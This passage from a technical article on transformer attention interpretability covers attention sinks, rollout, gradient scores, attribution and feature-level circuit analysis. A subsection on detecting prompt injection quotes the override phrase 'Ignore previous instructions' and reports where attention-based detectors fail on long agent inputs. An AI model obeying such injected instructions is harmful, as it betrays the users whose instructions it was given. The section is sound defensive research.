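In layer 21, the first token's share of attention fell from 83 to 4 percent. A gate replaced the sink only if it could close almost completely, separately for each head and depending on the current token. A sink lets an ordinary head almost shut off its output in the same way. The model with a separate gate for each entry of the output also predicted text better than the ungated model, with a perplexity of 5.76 instead of 6.03. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that gates replaced the sink when they depended on the current token's vector, but not when they were fixed.

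So models benefit from being able to switch heads off, and without a gate they learn to use a sink for this. The gate results show that a model can work well without sinks. They don't refute Barbero and colleagues, because a closed gate also prevents mixing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims to prove that sinks are necessary for tasks that depend on a trigger. If the proof concerns softmax attention without a gate, it doesn't contradict the gate results.

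### Heat maps and averages

If the first of 100 tokens receives 0.8 of the attention, the others share 0.2, or about 0.002 each. A token with 0.03 then has 15 times the typical probability, but on a colour scale from 0 to 0.8 it looks almost the same as the rest. Leaving the first column out of the colour scale makes such differences visible. The caption should state how much attention that column received, because otherwise an almost idle head looks like an active one.

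Many researchers go further, dropping the column and dividing each row by its new sum. For a single head this is harmless if they report the share they removed, but it can reverse a conclusion about several heads. Suppose one head is nearly idle and another is active:

| | First token | Name | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle head | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Active head | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.159 | 0.351 |
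| Drop column, rescale each head, then average | – | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average, then drop column and rescale | – | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Rescaling each head before averaging gives the idle head's remaining 2 percent as much influence as all of the active head's attention, so the name ends up with more weight than the verb. Averaging the heads before rescaling avoids this.

Comparisons between texts have a similar problem. Suppose a head's attention to a name is 0.02 in one text and 0.10 in another, while its attention to the first token is 0.9 in the first text and 0.5 in the second. The name's share of the remaining attention is 0.2 in both. The head is more active in the second text, but it doesn't favour the name over the other remaining tokens any more than in the first. Reporting the first token's share and the name's share of the rest separately shows which of the two changed.

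In the example, masking the first token during a run would multiply the idle head's other attention probabilities by 50, so a knockout experiment should normally leave that token unmasked.

If a model has output gates or, like gpt-oss, a learned sink, a head that puts little attention on the first token may still contribute little to the output.

### Punctuation and image patches

Dropping the first column doesn't always remove every sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B. In Llama 2 7B, they also found them at the first full stop or newline, and in Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, also at commas and words such as "and" and "of". Attention concentrated on these tokens too, so a head that seems to track sentence boundaries may just be idle. Gu and colleagues found that in layers with a sliding window, the sink stays at the first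 token of the text rather than moving to the first token of each window, so later rows in these layers usually have no sink.

In image models, the position of the sink can vary between pictures. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations at varying patches in CLIP and DINOv2, but none in MAE. If a heat map highlights a patch of empty sky, that patch may be a sink and have no bearing on what the picture shows. Some newer models have registers, extra tokens that don't belong to any part of the image and can absorb this attention, although *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that registers can become sinks themselves. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, replacing all register vectors with their averages over 10,000 images left accuracy at 87.0 percent, so the registers contributed almost nothing specific to the image.

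Sink positions vary, so it is safer to search for sinks than to assume where they are. The `massive` variable in the code above uses Sun, Chen and colleagues' loose definition of a massive activation: an entry above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. Sinks can form without massive activations, so it also helps to look for columns that receive high attention from most rows in many heads. Tokens with massive activations also distort averages of residual vectors. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that the length of one token's vector can dominate all the others.

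### Idle heads and heads that use the first token

A head may be idle for one token and active for the next. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The start token's value vector is the shortest in their example and the apostrophe's is the longest. This head would look useless on a text without apostrophes, so calling a head "dormant" is safe only after testing it on varied texts.

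If every text begins with the same start token, each head of a causal model computes the same value vector for that token in every text. The first position therefore can't supply information about the text, and only the amount of attention it gets can vary.

If the text begins with an ordinary word, a head that attends to it may be using the word itself or only using the first position as a sink. When a text starts with "Mary" and a head attends to her name, putting a neutral sentence in front can show which is happening. If the attention stays at the first position, "Mary" was only a sink, and if it follows the name, the head responds to the name's content. The neutral sentence shouldn't end in a full stop in a model where full stops become sinks.

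The length of the first token's contribution, measured after the value and output matrices, shows whether the head adds anything when it attends there. Even a contribution of noticeable size may be the same in every text. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink tokens in Llama 2 7B add nearly the same vector at every position. They also changed four massive activations in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero lowered average accuracy on five tests from 69.0 to 36.8 percent, but setting them to their average values left it at 68.9 percent, so the model relies on these constants even though they carry no information about the text.

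A researcher can also replace the first token's contribution to a single head's output with its average over many texts, leaving the other attention probabilities unchanged. If this changes the model's answer, the answer depended on either the first word's content or how much attention the head gave it in this text. If every text begins with the same start token, only the amount of attention can explain the change.

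## Do scores built from attention predict what drives an output?

The length of a token's contribution shows whether a head is idle, and it is also the simplest correction to attention as a measure of importance. Other corrections combine attention across several layers, account for which answer needs explaining, or use experiments to determine which heads to rely on. Some recent detectors use attention only to predict that something has gone wrong, without trying to explain the output.

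### Value-weighted attention

Kobayashi and colleagues score each token by the length of the vector it adds to the head's output:

scoreᵢⱼ = ‖aᵢⱼ vⱼ W_O‖

In the three-token example, token 1 has 66.5 percent of the attention but 7.5 percent of the total score, while token 2 has 24.5 percent of the attention and 82.4 percent of the total score.

In BERT, this correction changes the scores most for separator tokens. The more attention a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector's length, while attention hardly depended on frequency (0.06).

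Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the score on translation from German to English. For each English word fed into the decoder, they picked the German word with the highest score and compared the pairs with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent with attention probabilities and 25.0 percent with lengths. Two programs built for word alignment had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent. The lengths match human judgement better than the attention probabilities do, but this comparison doesn't test whether the translation depended on the matched words.

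A token's score across several heads should be the length of the sum of the heads' vectors. If one head adds (1, 0) for a token and another adds (−1, 0), together they add nothing for that token, although the lengths of their vectors sum to 2.

Value weighting still covers only one layer, where each vector already mixes information from several tokens. It also doesn't measure whether a contribution points towards the answer or away from it.

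### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input tokens. Both start by averaging a layer's heads into one table, A. Because the residual stream also carries each token's own vector forward, they mix this table in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

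Â = (A + I) / 2

**Rollout** multiplies these tables, from the last layer down to the first:

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

Each entry of R adds up all the routes from an input token to a final position, and the weight of a route is the product of its steps. With the eager model from earlier, the code is short:

```python
r = torch.eye(outputs.attentions[0].shape[-1])
for a in outputs.attentions:
    a = a[0].float().mean(0).cpu()             # average over heads
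    r = (a + torch.eye(len(a))) / 2 @ r
```

The chicken example, reduced to two layers and the tokens "chicken", "it" and "tired", shows what this adds.

| | Chicken | It | Tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, attention from "it" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Layer 1, attention from "tired" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, attention from "tired" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rollout for "tired" | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
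| Flow for "tired" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

After mixing with the identity matrix, the layer-2 row for "tired" is 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The layer-1 rows are 0.4, 0.6 and 0 for "it", and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for "tired". The rollout score for "chicken" is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22. Most of that score (0.16) comes through "it", a route that the layer-2 pattern alone doesn't show.

**Flow** treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could pass from an input token to the final position. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so "chicken" gets 0.4 through "it" and 0.1 through "tired", for a total score of 0.5. Each input token's score is calculated separately, so the scores don't sum to 1. Flow is also slow to calculate. According to Abnar and Zuidema, the amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so a text twice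 as long takes 16 times as much.

They tested both methods on a small six-layer encoder they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. As a reference, they replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the prediction. The table gives the average rank correlation with this reference over 2,000 sentences.

| Score | First layer | Third layer | Last layer |
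|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow clearly beat raw attention from the last layer, but raw attention from the first layer did almost as well as either. None of the methods worked well on a sentiment classifier built from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. In its last layer, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

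#### What rollout leaves out

Rollout gives the attention part and the token's own vector equal weight, whatever their actual sizes. If the attention part made up a tenth of each new vector rather than half, the same calculation would give "chicken" a score of 0.025 instead of 0.22.

Rollout also leaves out the value vectors. If the value vector of "chicken" were zero in the first layer, no information about the chicken would reach "it" or "tired", but the rollout score would stay at 0.22. Rollout leaves out the feedforward parts too, which can strengthen or erase the information a token has received. If the first one erased everything "it" had received about the chicken, only the 0.06 through "tired" could remain, but the score would still be 0.22.

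Averaging the heads causes another error. One head may copy information about the chicken to "it", while a later head reads only the position of "it". Rollout still counts the two steps as a path from "chicken" to the later token, even though the second head passes on no information about the chicken.

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout table encodes, not for how the model's internal vectors actually evolve.

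Abnar and Zuidema used encoders without a causal mask and warned that in decoders both methods would favour the first tokens, because more positions can attend to them. They suggested correcting for the number of available tokens, but this doesn't remove the effect of an attention sink. Suppose every later token gives the first token 0.8 of its attention in each layer, which becomes 0.4 after averaging with the identity matrix. The first token can attend only to itself, so any score that reaches it stays there. After ten layers, all the other tokens together hold 0.6¹⁰ of the score, or about 0.6 percent.

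### Gradients and relevance

Rollout gives one set of scores per text, regardless of which answer is being explained. For "Beats Music is owned by", the scores would be the same for "Apple" as for "Google". Using gradients makes the scores specific to an answer.

The gradient of an answer's score with respect to an attention probability shows how fast the score would rise if that probability grew. Multiplying the two gives gradient-weighted attention:

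scoreᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ × ∂y / ∂aᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ (vⱼ W_O · g)

Here y is the answer's score, and g is the direction of change in the head's output that raises y fastest. The formula therefore depends on the value vector's size and direction as well as the attention probability.

Suppose the value vectors in the three-token example are again (0.1, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1), and g is (−0.5, 2), so a value vector's first entry counts against the answer and its second counts in favour.

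| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Length of contribution | 0.067 | 0.734 | 0.090 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | −0.033 | −0.367 | 0.180 |

Token 3 receives the least attention but is the only one that supports the answer. Token 2, which has by far the longest contribution, works against it.

The gradient applies to small changes. Setting token 2's probability to zero raises the answer's score by exactly 0.367 only if the later layers respond linearly. Under the same condition, masking token 2 before the softmax would raise the score by 0.415 instead, because the softmax would redistribute token 2's probability to the other two tokens.

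Some gradient scores leave out the values. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the gradient of a head's output with respect to a token's value vector is just the attention probability, so a score that uses only this gradient ignores the values, as raw attention does.

*Relevance propagation* works backwards from the answer's score and divides it among the inputs of each step in proportion to what they contributed. If a value of 3 came from adding 2 and 1, the 2 would get two thirds of the relevance. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines this with gradients and rollout. In each layer, it multiplies the relevance of every attention entry by its gradient, sets negative results to zero, averages the heads and adds the identity matrix. It then multiplies the layers' tables together. The resulting heat map is specific to one answer but shows only support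 for it. In the three-token example, token 2 would disappear from the map although it has the largest effect.

The same paper criticises the original tests of rollout and flow for judging the scores only against measures from the network under study and comparing them only with raw attention. The objection is partly fair, because a human-made reference is independent of the network. But such a reference measures whether an explanation is plausible, so removing tokens and observing the same network is still the better test of faithfulness.

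Some gradient methods work better than others. In Serrano and Smith's classifiers, gradients often predicted what drove the output better than attention did. In the translation test, however, a gradient method aligned words less accurately than Kobayashi and colleagues' vector lengths did.

### Learning which heads to rely on

The formulas so far treat all heads alike or weight them by a fixed rule. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* instead learns one coefficient per head from removal experiments. Its method, AT2, scores a source, such as a sentence in the prompt, as follows:

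score = Σ θₕ × (attention from the answer to the source in head h)

The sum runs over all heads in all layers. For each head, AT2 adds up the attention to the source's tokens and averages it over the tokens of the answer. The coefficients θ come from training:

1. Take 2,000 prompts with the model's own answers.
2. For each one, hide a random half of the sources, on average, with an attention mask in every layer and head. Measure the probability of the original answer. Repeat this 32 times.
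3. Choose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources correlate as closely as possible with the measured probabilities (converted to log-odds).

Training AT2 takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model, but a new answer then requires no removals. AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention probabilities after a run with a fused kernel.

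An example about American football shows why the heads need different coefficients. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, wrote that a kicker had made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. Head 4 in layer 19 attended to exactly these three numbers in the prompt, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging over all heads gave the highest score to a token with no obvious connection to the answer.

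The researchers evaluated AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of questions and news articles. They also evaluated it on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, tracing the model's answers back to its written reasoning. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much less probable the answer became. Another checked whether the scores predicted the effects of removing random sources. AT2 consistently did better than average attention and a gradient method. It did about as well as fitting a separate model to the effects of many removals for each answer, which takes at least 32 extra runs per answer. Average attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini.

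Coefficients from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as coefficients from the task itself, so they transfer between tasks, but they apply to only one model.

In a test on 4,000 questions that each require two of several passages, the researchers kept only the passages with the highest scores and asked the model again. Its answers improved more than when they chose passages by average attention or by testing 32 removals per question. This suggests that the scores identify useful passages, although a passage can help the model on its second attempt without having influenced its first answer.

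AT2 has one coefficient per head, so it can account for a head that usually contributes little, but not for a particular token that has a short value vector. It also adds up the scores of separate sources, which gives wrong predictions when sources are redundant. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the answer has a probability of 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 if both are missing. Removing one sentence lowers the probability by 0.8 if the other is already gone and by 0 if it isn't. If each sentence is randomly removed half the time, an additive score would give each one the average, 0.4, but removing either one from the full prompt would change nothing.

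### Detecting unsupported statements

AT2 predicts what happens when part of the prompt is missing. Other methods use attention to predict a property of the answer. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tried to detect statements that the supplied text doesn't support. For each head and each new token, they calculated a lookback ratio:

ratio = C / (C + N)

C is the average attention probability that a head gives to each token of the supplied text, and N is the average it gives to each token the model has already generated. Because these are per-token averages, a head can give most of its attention to the supplied text and still have a low ratio. For example, if 100 supplied tokens share 0.6 of the attention and 10 generated tokens share 0.4, C is 0.006, N is 0.04 and the ratio C/(C + N) is 0.13.

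A linear classifier (logistic regression) then combines the ratios of all 1,024 heads of Llama 2 7B. Chuang and colleagues trained it on the model's summaries of 1,000 news articles and its answers to 2,655 questions. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages, and people agreed with it on 97 percent of 70 sampled summaries.

The baseline was the same kind of classifier, but it read the model's hidden states, the residual vectors of one layer. The scores in the table are AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the first two columns of results, the detector received passages that were entirely supported or entirely unsupported. In the last two, it judged windows of eight tokens, which is closer to real use because nobody knows in advance where an error begins.

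| Training → test | Lookback, whole passages | Hidden states, whole passages | Lookback, windows | Hidden states, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers → answers | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Answers → summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Summaries → summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Summaries → answers | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.660 | 0.588 |

On windows from the same task, the detector that used hidden states did better than the one that used attention. On a new task both lost much of their accuracy, but the attention detector lost less. An AUROC of 0.66 is better than guessing but too low to rely on for individual statements.

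Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to guide the model as it generated text. The model generated eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, and the detector selected the one it scored as best supported. On a different set of news articles, this raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0 to 58.6 percent. Using a text classifier trained on about 731,000 labelled examples instead of the detector raised it to 59.0 percent.

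Chuang and colleagues applied the detector to Llama 2 13B by fitting a linear map from its 1,600 heads to the 7B model's 1,024 heads. When the task also changed, from answering questions to summarizing, the transferred detector's AUROC on whole passages was 0.735, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained directly on the 13B model.

The two models are closely related. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test on six models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, in which detectors were trained on five models and tested on the sixth, with each model held out in turn. The lookback detector averaged 0.515, close to chance. When similar heads were first matched across models, its average rose to 0.571, still below the 0.598 of a baseline that used only the probabilities of the generated tokens.

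The failure without matching is unsurprising. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but the lookback ratios of heads with the same number had a correlation of only 0.04 for one unsupported token. The ratios may still be useful in a model with its own labelled data.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues' detector, LEMON, uses the attention between individual tokens and ignores how the heads within a layer are numbered. It averaged 0.694 when it also used token probabilities and 0.656 without them. Attention patterns therefore seem to contain a modest signal that carries over to unseen models. An independent test would be valuable, because the researchers were comparing their own method with its competitors and another language model had supplied the labels for some models.

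### Detecting prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that a model is supposed to process, such as an email containing "Ignore previous instructions". Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) observed in *Attention Tracker* that during such attacks some heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. Their focus score is the attention from the last token of the prompt to the original instruction, averaged over a few selected heads, and a low score signals an attack.

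To select the heads, they used 30 random sentences, each with and without a simple attack attached. A head qualifies if

(μ_normal − 4σ_normal) − (μ_attack + 4σ_attack) > 0

where μ is the head's average attention to the instruction and σ the standard deviation. For example, a head that averages 0.6 on normal prompts and 0.1 under attack, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases, qualifies because 0.4 is greater than 0.3. In Llama 3 8B, only about 0.3 percent of heads passed. On deepset, a public collection of attacks, these few heads reached an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads together.

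Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99 on deepset and 0.99 to 1.00 on a second benchmark. Prompt-Guard, a detector that Meta trained on many attacks, scored 0.75 and 0.97 on the same benchmarks. Hung and colleagues concluded that the selected heads generalise across datasets and attacks.

In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested this claim on the same five models working as agents that read emails, bank records and other data through software tools. They also tested their own classifier, AttnDA, which weights every head by how well it separates attacks from normal prompts. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models.

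| Test data | Attention Tracker, heads from random sentences | Attention Tracker, heads from similar data | AttnDA, trained on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (bank and chat tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker worked again on deepset but performed close to chance on AgentDojo, whose inputs are much longer and more structured. In Qwen2 1.5B, 42 percent of heads attended *more* to the user's instruction during AgentDojo attacks. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards these heads, while AttnDA can use them. But AttnDA needed training data of the same kind as the test data. When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on one of the other three datasets, it scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo.

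The AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain. AttnDA's 0.94, for example, has a 95 percent interval of 0.84 to 1.00. Even so, transfer to AgentDojo was poor in four of the five models, with Gemma 2 9B the exception at 0.83. HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, sponsored the work.

As with the lookback ratio, attention transferred better to new datasets than hidden states did. Across all pairs of different training and test datasets, AttnDA averaged 0.79, Attention Tracker 0.75 and a classifier on hidden states 0.58. One likely reason is that hidden states contain more detail about the particular words, which a classifier can learn by mistake.

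These detectors need only the last row of each pattern. Kawasaki and Lee used eager attention, which raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB at 2,048 tokens. A custom attention function that computes just the last row, like the one shown earlier, would avoid most of that increase.

### Why a good predictor need not be the cause

Hung and colleagues found that more successful types of injection attack drew more attention away from the original instruction. But a head's attention can predict an attack's success without contributing to it, because both can have the same cause. An injected instruction changes the residual vectors of many tokens, and these changes can make the head attend elsewhere and separately make the model follow the attacker.

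A detector can also rely on a correlation that doesn't reflect what causes errors. Suppose errors become more common towards the end of long summaries, and some head's lookback ratio falls as the summary gets longer. A classifier could then use this head to predict errors even if the head didn't contribute to them. The classifier would probably fail on a task where errors come early. Chuang and colleagues' method for improving summaries doesn't show whether the heads contribute to errors, because it selects among finished continuations without changing the attention patterns.

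For someone who only wants to flag suspicious cases, none of this matters as long as the detector works on new data of the same kind. A claim about how the model works requires changing something and observing the result. The change has to match the claim:

- *This sentence influenced the answer.* Remove the sentence and measure how much the answer's probability changes.
- *This head carried the influence.* Leave the sentence in the prompt and block only this head's attention to it.
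- *The shift in attention made the attack succeed.* During an attack, give the selected heads the attention they would have paid to the instruction in a normal prompt, and see whether the model obeys its user again.

AT2 is trained and tested on the effects of removing parts of the input, which supports using its scores to predict those effects. Its coefficients don't show which heads move the information that the answer needs. If two heads always attend to the same sentence but only one moves that information, their attention predicts the effect of removing the sentence equally well, and training may give either head the larger coefficient. Blocking each head separately would distinguish them, unless other heads compensate for the loss.

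## Can analysis explain why a head attends where it does?

Blocking a head's attention to a sentence can show that the answer depended on that attention, but not why the head attended to that sentence rather than another. The attention pattern doesn't explain this either, because it contains only the result of matching queries with keys. The reason is in the residual vectors from which the head computed those queries and keys.

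### Splitting a score into pairs of features

An attention score is bilinear, which means that splitting either residual vector into parts also splits the score into parts. The parts that researchers usually choose are sparse features, directions in the residual stream that are active on only a small share of tokens, often tokens with something recognisable in common. A separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder finds these directions and gives each one a strength at every token. If feature p has direction uₚ and strength fᵢₚ at token i, the score is approximately

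sᵢⱼ = Σₚ Σᵣ fᵢₚ fⱼᵣ wₚᵣ,  with wₚᵣ = (uₚW_Q) · (uᵣW_K) / √d

Each term pairs one feature at the query token with one at the key token. The weight wₚᵣ comes from the head's query-key circuit and is the same for every text, although in models with rotary position embeddings it depends on the distance between the tokens. The sum is exact once it includes terms for the biases and for whatever the features don't capture.

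Suppose a head is updating the second "Aunt" in a text and can attend to "Sally", "Tom" and "sad". At "Aunt", the feature "a name comes next" has strength 2 and the feature "aunt" has strength 1. "Sally" has strength 1 for the feature "name" and 2 for "name of an aunt". "Tom" has strength 2 for "name" and 0 for "name of an aunt", and "sad" has neither feature.

| Feature at "Aunt" | Feature at the earlier token | Weight | Part of the score for "Sally" | Part of the score for "Tom" |
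|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name comes next | Name | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| A name comes next | Name of an aunt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aunt | Name | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Aunt | Name of an aunt | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total score | | | 2 | 1 |

With a score of 0 for "sad", these are the scores of the three-token example, so "Sally" gets a probability of 0.665.

The softmax makes it harder to say how much of that probability each pair accounts for. Removing "name of an aunt" from "Sally" lowers the token's score from 2 to 0.5 and its probability from 0.665 to 0.307. If the other two tokens had scores of −8, the same removal would lower the probability only from 0.9999 to 0.9996. A pair that adds 5 to every token's score would not change the probabilities, even though it would rank first in any list of contributions to the scores.

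Comparing two tokens avoids part of this problem, because the difference between their scores determines the ratio of their probabilities. In the example, "Sally" scores 1 higher than "Tom". The aunt's-name feature adds 1.5 to that lead. The pair "a name comes next" and "name" raises both scores, but it raises the score of "Tom" by 1 more, which reduces the lead. However, the answer depends on which token is chosen for comparison, and a long text contains thousands.

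*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies a softmax directly to the table of feature pairs, as if each feature were a token competing for attention. This gives an idea of which features a head tends to attend to in general. In a real text, though, a token has many features at once and competes only with the other tokens in that text.

### The gap in attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) represents a model's computation on one prompt as an attribution graph. The nodes are features from transcoders, which replace the feedforward layers, and the edges show how strongly one feature influences another. To keep these influences linear, the method freezes every attention pattern at its value from the original run. The graph can therefore trace information through a head but can't explain why the head attends where it does. Later studies still freeze attention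 patterns, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which also freezes the scale of each normalisation step.

For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", such a graph had an edge from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". The edge is correct but leaves out the main step, how the model picked out that word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues aimed to explain this step in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). An earlier paper, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), had already traced which sparse features produce a query-key match, but in less depth.

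Their method splits the scores into feature pairs, as above, and calculates how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. A head's contribution is its attention probability multiplied by how well the source feature, after passing through the value-output circuit, matches the target feature. Calculating this for features many layers apart is impractical because information could take too many routes. With 32 heads per layer, there are 32,768 ways to pass through one head in each of three layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. The drawback is that influences through the feedforward parts are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt in question.

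### Four cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

**Aunt Sally.** The heads that carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt" tended to attend to names in general and also to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from only the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. They had to change roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads to get this result, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

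With "Aunt Mary Sue" in the prompt, two matches contributed independently to the head's attention. "Mary" at the query matched "token after Mary" at the key, and the aunt-or-uncle feature at the query matched the same feature at the key. A single label such as "induction" would hide that both matches drew attention to the same place.

Given the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", Haiku predicts "grand". The heads responsible depended on "opposite" features at the query. Suppressing those features led the model to predict "petit" and its synonyms. Suppressing "adjective" features at the key had a similar but smaller effect.

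Kamath and colleagues studied how Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with three years as options. In the heads that selected the letter, query features for being about to answer such a question matched a "correct answer" feature at the key. The query's bias term also favoured correct answers, so these heads tend to attend to them even outside multiple-choice questions. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" feature at option B, the correct one, and adding it to A or C. But they couldn't work out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because the terms for what the autoencoder misses hid the inputs from other tokens.

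Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected the model to recall the right colour and compare it with the one stated, but found no clear evidence of this. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries shifted attention from the first set to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The fixed-attention graph was especially unhelpful for the banana prompts, because "banana" supplied similar features in both and the prompts differed in which heads moved them.

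Kamath and colleagues note that their method examines one pair of tokens at a time, so finding out why a head *didn't* attend elsewhere takes manual inspection. They also left out the effect of position, which should matter if a text mentions several aunts. They don't expect a head to play the same role in other texts as it did in these prompts.

### What the same heads do in other texts

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for examining a head over many texts. One early head in Haiku, previously known for helping to measure line length, turned out to have three jobs. It attends from a line break to the previous one, from the end of a split word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the initial 1. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for each job.

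Splitting the scores on individual examples suggested that, in years, the head simply matches "1" with any three-digit ending. But when the researchers tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. An explanation that fits each example examined can therefore fail as a general rule.

None of the texts that most activated the multiple-choice head were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find and copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. The features that mark relevance in different settings are almost unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one general job, though they say their description of that job isn't precise enough to test.

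A third head shows why token labels can mislead. It was tested on 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one of them was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. In an ordinary text about Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written a "Zambian" feature. Changing "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the explanation predicted.

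### Low-rank sparse attention

If heads have several jobs, replacing them with simpler units may be better than explaining them as they are. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the hypothesis of attention superposition, which is that one head can do several jobs and one job can be spread over several heads. They point to heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also complete acronyms, and to a toy example in which two heads shared five jobs.

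Their method, Lorsa, trains a substitute for each attention layer. It takes the same input and learns to reproduce the layer's output, with three changes:

- It has far more heads. The 12 heads of each layer in Pythia-160M become about 6,000, and the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B become about 32,000.
- Each head reads one number from every token and writes in one fixed direction.
- Only the most active heads contribute at each token, 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama.

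Some of the new heads were versions of known types, often more specialised. One performs induction only for "you", which two induction heads in the original model did in almost equal shares. In Llama, three heads carried information about the first number in "36 + 62 =". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

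The new heads simplify what a head moves more than they simplify why it attends where it does. Reducing the size of queries and keys made the substitute much less accurate, so He and colleagues kept them at full size and let 64 or 128 heads share one set. They acknowledge that this sharing makes it doubtful whether the heads can be understood separately. Most of the new heads were also inactive. In the 2026 conference version, they add induction heads that match characters rather than whole tokens.

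Combining Lorsa with transcoders adds attention units to the attribution graph. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the feature pairs behind each unit's attention. OpenMOSS, which developed Lorsa, released the components in April 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page.

### Is one job really spread over several heads?

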